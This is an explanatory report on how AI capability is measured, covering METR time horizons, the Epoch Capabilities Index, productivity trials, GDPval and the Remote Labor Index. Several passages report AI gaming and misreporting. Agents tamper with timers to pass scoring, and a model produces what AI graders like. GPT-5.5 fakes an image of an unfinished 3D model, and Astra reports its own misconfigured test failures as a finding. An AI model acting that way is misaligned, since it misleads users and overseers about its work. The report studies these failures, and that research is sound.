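The number of manuscripts isn't a count of solved problems. Monitor.hr's *Napokon računalo koje* reports that, after the criticism over Navier–Stokes, OpenAI worked with independent experts to prepare a release of solutions to 372 open problems. The solutions took about three hours of reasoning on average, so not every result needed thousands of agents.

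The Yang–Mills result covers the first half of another Millennium problem, showing that a theory physicists already use is mathematically sound. It does not prove the second half, which says that the theory predicts no massless particles. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* notes that the proof builds on techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, thinks ten people like Balaban would have finished the first half by the 1990s. He sees no comparable starting point for the second half and guesses that a proof is "pretty far off". If he is right, these models may be much better at completing a difficult research programme than at starting one.

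The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, has the strongest outside confirmation. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative ran it through several independent proof checkers and certified both the proof and the statement of the problem. Alpöge steered Claude towards a promising approach, and Claude then made advances involving some mathematics he hadn't mastered. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the Fields medallist James Maynard as saying that no human yet fully understands the proof. The Clay Institute hasn't decided whether to award the prize, and its rules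 require publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years.

It is much less clear how often models succeed on open problems, because companies announce what worked, while benchmarks also report failures. In September OpenAI set its agents on every open Millennium problem and a few others, and it then announced a solution to one of the Millennium problems. Mathematics also differs from most professions in that a computer program can confirm a finished piece of work in a day.

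### Memorised answers and faulty tests

Memorised answers can inflate scores on ordinary benchmarks a lot. If a model can really solve half the problems and has memorised the answers to a fifth of them, it scores 20% plus half of the remaining 80%, or 60% instead of 50%.

SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard test of coding ability, consists of 500 real bug reports from public software projects, and the fixes are public too. It is called "Verified" because people had screened the problems. In an audit published in February 2026, OpenAI concluded that the test had lost its value as a measure of coding. Leading models had been trained on some of the problems. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty test cases that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, so a flawless programmer could have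 scored as low as 84%.

Epoch AI also corrected FrontierMath in June 2026, addressing errors in 42% of its problems. Faulty questions usually lower models' scores and memorised answers raise them, so an uncorrected score could be too low or too high.

Models have made large gains on private questions, new games and unsolved problems, all of which reduce the risk of memorisation, so memorisation can't explain most of the progress since 2024. But a developer can train a model for a style of test without seeing its questions, and Bengio and colleagues warn that the resulting gains don't always carry over to real applications. Detecting this requires a different kind of task, not just new questions in the same style.

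### What an exam leaves out

Benchmark authors prefer tasks that they can mark cheaply and consistently, and reinforcement learning works best on those same tasks. In 2025, models were already scoring 85% on PhD-level science questions, but Bengio and colleagues reported success rates below 40% on simulated customer service and other realistic workplace tests.

Test designers have responded by testing less clearly defined work. Head Topics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark* describes how OpenAI surveyed about 4,000 people on what they wanted from an assistant, then had about 100 users write tasks and rubrics. On the resulting test, GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, scored 49.3%, and GPT-6 Astra, released nine months later, scored 80%. So models are improving on work without a single right answer, at least as OpenAI measures it. But models can learn to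 exploit their graders, as Karpathy warned. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will like, which may not be what the user meant.

He also finds that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. This is one reviewer's impression, though he says most of the feedback he saw was also negative. Working out what is wanted is often a large part of a job, but an exam question wouldn't test it because the examiner has already decided exactly what to ask.

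Employers also need consistent quality. On AA-AnalystAgent, which asks questions about real spreadsheets and reports, OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. That implies a success rate on a single attempt of between 62.5% and 91%. The rate would be 62.5% if the model always got some questions right and always got the rest wrong, and 91% (the fifth root of 0.625) if every question were equally hard for it. At 91%, the system would look excellent on a test that scores single attempts, but a manager couldn't tell in advance which reports to check.

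*Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability* (Levytam, 2026) describes a new Google DeepMind test that repeats and slightly varies easy questions to see whether the answers stay correct. Top models still make mistakes on it.

### Fields with and without good tests

Mathematics has the best tests, since there are always open problems and Lean can check the answers. Programming has the next best, provided someone audits the test cases. Science has good tests of work done on a computer. On Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, which tests agents on scientific research, Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 74.6%. Laboratory skill is much harder to test. Robotics tests often use simulations, such as RoboDojo, in which a model controls a two-armed robot. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, compared with 27.6% for its predecessor.

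Newer tests in law and finance rely on rubrics. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced the broadest recent test, also called GDPx, in November. It covers 11 fields, including chip design, biology, law and quantitative trading, and the best model scored only 12% at launch. That leaves a lot of room for improvement, but the room may not last long, since scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 62.7% in six months. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but found it bad at software engineering. The test has 206 tasks, or about 19 per field, which is too few to measure ability in any one field precisely.

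GDPx leaves out government, real estate and insurance because its designers expect AI to earn most of its early revenue elsewhere. Such commercial priorities leave some occupations with few tests, regardless of how well AI could do them. Other occupations, such as teaching and management, are hard to test because their results depend on other people and may take a year to appear. A benchmark can grade a lesson plan, for example, but not the teaching itself. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI requires AI to outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Existing benchmarks could show that a system falls short of that standard, but not that it meets it.

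## Extrapolating from task length and combined test scores

A test that saturates as quickly as FrontierMath Tier 4 did can't show how AI changes over many years. Two measures cover longer periods by putting easy and hard tasks on one scale. METR's time horizon ranks tasks by how long they take people, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks. Forecasters extend the trend in each measure into the future.

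### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the time horizon. They collected 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the easiest is to identify which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person three seconds. A typical one-hour task is to work out from examples how to convert data between two formats and write a program that does it. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

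They then paid skilled professionals, with an average of about five years' experience, to do most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person took an hour and another took four, the task counts as two hours long, because √(1 × 4) = 2. The researchers estimated the lengths of another 21 tasks themselves.

Each AI agent made about eight attempts at each task, and the researchers counted every attempt as a success or a failure. They then fitted a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and runs between 0 and 1, to predict an agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time:

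p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the task's length in human time, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the agent's 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives 80%. For example, if h is 120 minutes and β is 0.8, using natural logarithms, the agent has a 50% chance of completing a two-hour task and a 25% chance of completing an eight-hour one. Its 80% horizon is about 21 minutes.

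The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the agent works. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts new results, explains that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also doesn't count a collection of short jobs as one long task. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each take one. By this rule, much of the Bun port consisted of many short tasks, since agents could translate its 1,448 files largely separately.

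### From four minutes to more than 16 hours

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its suite to 228 tasks and remeasured 14 newer models. The table combines some of those results with two later ones.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
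| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

The first five rows predate 3 March, when METR fixed a mistake in how it fitted the curves. The fix shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20%. At one doubling every four months, a 20% cut delays a forecast date by about six weeks. Ajeya Cotra (2026) gave the Opus 4.6 figures two days after the fix, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and warned readers not to take 12 hours literally.

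When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR published its next major update in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. It found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding.

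The doubling time depends on which models go into the calculation.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025, original tasks | 207 days | 3.4x |
| 2019 to 2025, revised tasks where available | 196.5 days | 3.6x |
| Since 2023, revised tasks | 131 days | 6.9x |
| Since 2024, revised tasks | 89 days | 17x |

### Extrapolating to a working month

Kwa and colleagues chose a month of work, about 167 hours, as a milestone. New employees often start to be useful after roughly that long, so an AI that could do month-long tasks might be able to learn a job's context as they do. Going from 12 hours to 167 is a 13.9-fold increase, or 3.8 doublings. The table starts from the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in early February 2026, and its outer columns use the two ends of METR's interval for that model.

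| Doubling time | Starting from 5.3 hours | Starting from 12 hours | Starting from 66 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | April 2027 | January 2027 | June 2026 |
| Four months | October 2027 | May 2027 | July 2026 |
| 196.5 days | October 2028 | February 2028 | October 2026 |

The choice of doubling time moves the middle date by 13 months, and uncertainty about a single model's horizon matters just as much. All three dates in the last column have passed. If the trend has continued, either Opus 4.6's true horizon was well below 66 hours or some newer model can already do month-long tasks of this kind half the time.

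The fastest rate is based on the fewest models, so it is the least certain. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in a similar recent trend because it relied on only seven models. But people who used the slower rate have been too cautious so far. Kwa and colleagues' central estimate for a month-long horizon was mid-2029. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, which was already a little above the long-run trend. Opus 4.6 got halfway there within weeks, and she concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative.

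### How errors add up

All of these dates are for a 50% success rate, and few employers would keep someone who failed half their assignments. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus objects both to that threshold and to measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans.

Toby Ord has proposed a simple model of how reliability falls as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in each minute of human work that a task contains. Its success rate then falls like the radioactivity of a decaying substance, with the 50% horizon as the half-life:

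p = 0.5^(t/h)

Setting p to 0.8 gives t = h × (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5), or 0.32h. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of 3.9 hours and a 99% horizon of about ten minutes.

Claude Opus 4.5 doesn't fit this model well. METR first measured its 50% horizon at 289 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been about 93 minutes. METR measured 27 minutes, which is 0.09 of the 50% horizon. For the models in the original study, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% ones, or ratios of 0.17 to 0.25. These are closer to Ord's 0.32 but still below it.

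A likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ a lot in how hard they are for AI. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Under Ord's model, GPT-5 would have had a roughly even chance of succeeding at each task.

A small share of impossible tasks greatly shortens the 80% horizon. Suppose an agent lacks a skill needed for 16% of tasks, whatever their length, and has a constant failure rate per unit of task length on the rest. Its 80% horizon is then about 0.09 of its 50% horizon, the same ratio as for Opus 4.5. Other mixtures could also produce that ratio, so this is only one possible explanation.

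If some tasks are impossible for an agent, repeated attempts help less than the average success rate suggests. Even with unlimited attempts and a perfect way to recognise a correct answer, GPT-5 would complete only about two-thirds of the tasks.

METR replies that the stricter bar delays the trend without changing its slope. In the original data, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207. The delay can still be long. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads an 80% horizon of 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview from METR's chart. Reaching 167 hours would take another 5.4 doublings. At four months per doubling, the 80% horizon would get there in early 2028, compared with May 2027 for the 50% horizon. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

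### Too few long tasks

METR can measure a model precisely only if its suite contains both tasks the model passes and tasks it fails. In the January suite, 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and METR has human times for only five of those and estimated the rest. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so its upper limit is very uncertain. METR's David Rein stressed on Twitter that the estimate is very noisy (Timothy Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*).

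Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. At the $120 an hour on the chart Ord used, one attempt at a month-long (167-hour) task would cost about $20,000. Excluding the very short tasks, only 286 of 558 human attempts in the original study succeeded. At that success rate, timing three successful attempts at each of 30 month-long tasks would cost about $3.5 million.

Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that the people METR timed were a very small and biased sample. This affects the estimated horizons more than their growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A systematic error as large as the differences between individuals would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, or only about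 five months of growth if horizons double every four months.

METR's trend could still understate how fast horizons are growing if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, because those tasks would look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this and has asked METR for it.

Another problem is that equal proportional increases in human time aren't equally hard for AI. William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as difficult for AI systems as tasks that take 30 minutes, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

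The leading models passed through this easy range between GPT-4 in March 2023 and o1 in December 2024. Lee puts o1's horizon at 40 minutes. Some of the rapid growth in 2024 may therefore have been less impressive than it looks, but the easy range can't explain the growth that followed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of one hour, and nine months later Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. Even if the March correction lowered the later figure by the full 20%, the horizon doubled about every four months.

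### Tidy tasks and unfamiliar projects

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, in ways that Witkin lists and that Kwa and colleagues themselves acknowledged. A program can score every task, no task involves working with other people or agents, resources are rarely limited, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences.

To test whether this matters, Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as novelty and an environment that changes during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. This is good evidence against the idea that AI is improving only at tidy work, but even the messiest tasks had automatic scoring. METR says that in later work, agents' success dropped substantially when it judged the whole result instead of relying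 on automatic scoring.

The people METR timed were also new to each project. In a small experiment on METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained it. The AI agents' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict, not the maintainers'. At those ratios, someone who knows the project would need 40 minutes to 2.4 hours for a task that takes a newcomer 12 hours, and 9 to 33 hours for one that takes a newcomer a month of work. METR therefore advises readers to think of its task lengths as the time a new hire or freelancer would need.

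Naam compares METR's trend with records of real research work at two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, he finds time horizons of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for unclear requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's tasks are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. If company researchers know their projects as well as METR's maintainers knew theirs, familiarity could account for a large part of that gap, but not all.

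He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. Growth seems faster at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The October rate for the longer tasks is higher than the March rate for tasks half as long. So at success rates of around 25 to 35%, the horizon more than doubled in seven months, assuming the mix of work stayed similar.

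An 80% horizon from real work is fragile for the same reason as the one for Opus 4.5. If a fifth of requests were impossible to fulfil, no agent could have an 80% horizon of any length. Naam's adjustment is meant to correct for this, and he says its uncertainty doesn't change his conclusions much. His comparison is good evidence that METR's figures overstate what agents do reliably in real research, but weaker evidence about how fast agents are improving.

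### Runs in which the model cheats

An agent sometimes passes a task by exploiting the scoring, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, an agent told to make a program faster might tamper with the timer instead. METR looks for such runs with keyword searches and language models. People then review the suspicious runs and change the scores where necessary. In January, METR also fixed or removed some tasks that were easy to cheat on.

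This should catch crude cheating, but some cases are matters of judgement. There are only 31 long tasks, so judging three of them differently can change an agent's success rate on long tasks by about 10 percentage points.

### Horizons outside software

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other fields, including self-driving and computer use. METR found similar exponential trends, though the horizons differed greatly between fields and the data were often less reliable. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude.

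If the horizon in some field is 50 times shorter than in software but doubles just as fast, the field is 5.6 doublings behind. The delay is slightly under two years if each doubling takes four months, or about three years if each takes 196.5 days. A thousandfold gap would mean a delay of three to five and a half years. Many fields would therefore follow software fairly soon if their horizons grow at the same pace, but METR's study covers too few fields to show that they do.

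### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI draws on a wider set of tests but isn't expressed in a human unit such as hours. Models rarely all take the same tests, so Epoch AI estimates the models' abilities and the tests' difficulty together. If models A and B both take a coding test, and B and C both take a science test, Epoch AI can use B's results to compare A and C.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes the calculation for a similar index made only from mathematics tests. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is:

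p = σ(a × (θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a model's ability is one unit above the difficulty, it has a 73% chance of answering correctly when a is 1 and an 88% chance when a is 2. METR's formula is almost the same, but it replaces b with the logarithm of the time humans take to do the task. Epoch instead estimates b from the models' own results.

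Epoch sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. The numbers are arbitrary, so the gap doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. By that rule, the 20 points between these models correspond to four doublings in the roughly 14 months between their releases, or about one every three and a half months. That agrees with METR's recent trend, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the rule is based on models that METR had measured.

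Forecasters also use the rule to estimate horizons too long for METR's suite to measure. Todd used Anthropic's internal version of the index to estimate that the strongest available models could do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. The estimate assumes that the relationship holds beyond 16 hours, where METR's measurements had become unreliable.

### Has progress sped up since 2024?

In an April 2026 study, Epoch AI tested four measures for acceleration: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, the mathematics index, and a measure based on WeirdML V2, in which a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools.

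A more flexible curve can always fit past data at least as well as a straight line, so a good fit isn't evidence of acceleration. Epoch instead judged eight kinds of curve by how well they predicted later results. It fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date, measured the curve's errors over the next six months, and then repeated this with a later date.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence that progress had sped up rather than followed a single straight line from 2023 onward. Predictions were best with two lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

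WeirdML showed no acceleration, possibly because developers had not trained models for such restricted conditions. The test also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so any acceleration would have been hard to detect.

The three measures that did show acceleration all rely heavily on mathematics and programming, so they are less convincing than three unrelated tests would be. Epoch warns that progress may have accelerated less on work that is harder to check. For mathematics and programming, though, the acceleration since 2024 now looks well established.

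It is less clear whether progress is still accelerating. Two straight lines would mean the pace changed once and then stayed constant. A hyperbola, which Epoch also tried, rises to infinity at a fixed date, much like the *AI 2027* curve that titotal criticised. Several accelerating curves predicted individual measures nearly as well as the two lines did, so Epoch couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

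The cause of the change matters too. Reasoning models arrived at about the same time as a large increase in inference compute and RL. Companies could expand RL quickly while it was cheap, but once RL takes up a large part of the training budget, it can grow only about as fast as the budget does, and progress might then slow. METR had seen no sign of such a slowdown when it explained its choice of an exponential trend. But it points out that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so the data can't show in advance where growth will level off.

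### What a month-long horizon would and wouldn't mean

A model with a month-long software horizon wouldn't necessarily be an expert at anything else. Kwa and colleagues contrast their milestone with the researcher Richard Ngo's "1-month AGI", an AI that outperforms most knowledgeable people who have a month for a task. Ngo argues that such a system would be better than humans at founding companies and making scientific discoveries. Kwa and colleagues forecast only software ability, though they think a model that reached their milestone might be quite capable in general, because different AI abilities have tended to improve together.

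Many readers missed this distinction. In 2025, Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* complained that people were treating the study as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years. It considered the study relevant to AGI mainly as evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. That conclusion is harder to defend now that horizons have grown faster than the original trend.

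METR's November update is the best evidence so far that models can be skilled at software without having comparable judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed the new tasks and said he wasn't surprised that models fell short on them.

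The failure at designing tests matters because designing them is an ordinary part of AI research. A company couldn't replace all its researchers with an AI that wrote excellent code for a month but never had a useful idea for an evaluation. A month-long software horizon in 2027 would therefore meet only part of the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone. TED-AI requires much more, including expert work in law, management and other fields where nobody has yet measured a comparable trend.

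## Controlled trials and graded professional work

A time horizon measures how hard a task a model can finish alone, but not whether the model helps people do their jobs. Researchers test that with randomised trials, in which they randomly assign people to work with or without access to AI. They also ask professionals to compare AI's work with a human expert's, to find out whether AI could do the job instead.

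### Programmers who took longer with AI

METR's first trial of this kind prompted the revision of *AI 2027*'s starting point. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked for an average of five years on projects averaging more than a million lines of code. Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether AI was allowed for each task.

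The programmers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each on average. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available between February and June 2025. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

Outside experts were even further off. Economists predicted a 39% reduction in time and machine learning experts a 38% reduction.

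The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks randomly assigned to AI were slightly harder, judging by the programmers' advance estimates. Adjusting for this gives the 19% slowdown. Its confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%, so the trial is better evidence that AI didn't speed these programmers up than that it slowed them by 19%.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five: the programmers were too optimistic about AI, they knew their projects extremely well, the projects were large and complex, AI's output was unreliable, and AI lacked unwritten knowledge about each project. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of AI's suggestions. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output, and only about 4% waiting for it.

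Several of these causes wouldn't apply to someone starting a small project or working on unfamiliar code, and Becker and colleagues say their results are compatible with large speedups in those settings. METR also ran an agent on a few of the trial's tasks. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that the agent's code often passed all the automated tests but very rarely passed manual review.

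The programmers' mistaken impressions may matter more than the slowdown itself. After hours of using the tools on work they knew well, they still thought the tools had sped them up. Surveys that ask workers, including those at AI companies, how much time AI saves them could have the same problem.

### Why the follow-up failed

METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones working on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the original programmers 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new programmers 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on the time either group took.

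METR considers even these estimates unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30 to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

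One programmer said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20. Leaving out a few such tasks can hide most of AI's benefit. Suppose a programmer has nine tasks that each take two hours with or without AI, and one that takes two hours with AI and 20 without. If he submits only the nine, the measured saving is zero. If he submits all ten, AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%.

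Some participants also ran several agents at once, or did other work while an agent was busy, so their reported hours per task were less reliable. METR thinks AI probably saved programmers more time in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the increase.

A refusal to work without AI shows that people value it, but not that it makes them faster, since the original programmers also liked a tool that was slowing them down. Some of them said working with AI took less effort. But the later programmers had better tools, and it is hard to see how someone could mistake a 20-hour job for a two-hour one.

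### Grading finished work

The trials measured AI as an assistant, whereas *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared its work directly with that of professionals. The OpenAI team had people with an average of 14 years' experience write 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs. The tasks cover 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy, and an expert takes about seven hours to do one. Typical products are reports, slide decks and spreadsheets.

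For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared the model's work with the expert's without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. In updated results, the best model won or tied about 74% of the time. Ties count in the model's favour, so a model as good as the experts would score somewhat above 50%.

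The graders sometimes had clues about whose work they were grading, such as Grok's occasional mentions of its own name. They agreed with each other on only 71% of judgements.

A high win rate doesn't translate directly into time saved, because someone has to check the work. Patwardhan and colleagues modelled a professional who tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the whole task herself if it isn't good enough:

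expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task, reviewing its output took 109 minutes, and a professional working alone needed 404 minutes. GPT-5's win rate was 39%. If the professional reviews every output and does the task herself when the model's output doesn't win, the expected time is about 360 minutes. She therefore works only 1.12 times as fast as she would alone, although GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as she was. If nothing else changed, a win rate of 74% would make her about 1.85 times as fast.

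Faster models save little additional time because review takes far longer than running the model. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra needed 24 turns per GDPval task, compared with 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-5 runs for only 4.5 minutes per task, so even an instant model would save no more than that.

The calculation leaves out the cost of serious mistakes that reviewers miss. When graders looked again at the GPT-5 work that had lost to the expert's, they most often called it acceptable but weaker. They rated about 3% of the losing work catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis. That is just under 2% of all GPT-5's work. A company might tolerate this rate for slide decks but not for medical advice.

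### Whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) sets a harder test. It uses 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, who supplied the client's brief, the input files and the finished work. The projects include animation, architecture, music production and data analysis. In total, they took over 6,000 hours, and clients paid about $144,000 for them.

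An agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer. Three evaluators then decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent at launch, Manus, succeeded on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' submissions, corrupted or unusable files in 18%, and missing parts in 36%, including a video that ran eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

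The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best score had risen to 15.8% by mid-2026, achieved by Claude Fable 5. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Part of the rise came from better support for the agents, which now had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised drafts until they improved. This makes the new scores a better guide to what AI can do but a less exact measure of how much the models themselves improved.

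Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project. If it had spent the full budget on every project, each accepted one would have cost about $950 in computation, more than the roughly $600 clients paid freelancers on average. Many runs probably cost less, but someone would also have to find the one project in six that was good enough.

AI can't yet do that sorting. The Center built an automated judge and tuned it to agree with human evaluators about earlier models, but the judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as people did. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom when the actual 3D model was crude and unfinished. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D file to catch this.

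### The gap between the two scores

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Average human time | About 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Typical work | Documents, slides, spreadsheets | Design, 3D models, video, audio |
| Standard | Preferred to an expert's work, or tied | Acceptable to a client and as good as the freelancer's |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 1.7% |
| Best model at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Latest best score found | About 74% | 15.8% |

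Both tests included GPT-5, so the gap can't be due only to different models. Task length explains less of the gap than the averages suggest. On GDPval, win rates fall steadily as tasks get longer, but the Center for AI Safety found that success on its own projects stayed flat or rose slightly with length. Models failed at some jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as writing down music by ear, and finished some that take a person hours, such as digital art.

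This also complicates extending METR's time horizons beyond software. If longer projects in a field aren't harder for AI, a time horizon doesn't summarise AI's ability in that field, and doubling times from coding won't predict when AI can do the work.

The kind of work probably matters more. A model can reread a report it has written, but to check an animation or a building design it has to operate complex software and judge what it sees or hears. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures to agents' inability to check and fix such work.

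GDPval's prompts also describe in detail what is wanted. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened them to 42% of their original length, removing hints such as where to find data, GPT-5 did worse. Freelance briefs are often less detailed, though Mazeika and colleagues kept only projects whose brief and files contained enough information to finish the job. Neither test lets the worker ask questions or work in a team. Missing context may therefore explain part of the gap between the scores, but it is a stronger reason to think that both scores overstate what AI can do in an ordinary job.

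The grading standards differ too. On GDPval, a report with a mistake can still win if the expert's report is worse, whereas a freelance client may reject an otherwise excellent video because one scene is missing. Small chances of failing each requirement add up over a project, just as they do over the steps of an agent's task.

Epoch AI found the same pattern when it gave leading models some of its own regular tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results as it would an employee's work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average, but a manager would have rejected or returned every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its test runs produced no answer, then reported these failures as a finding about the models.

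A small improvement could therefore make many tasks automatable at once, if the models are close to meeting every requirement. That had already happened with basic chart-making, which Hong and colleagues dropped from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. Epoch now partly automates it. But the remaining requirements may be the hard ones, in which case 65% is weak evidence of how close the models are to meeting them.

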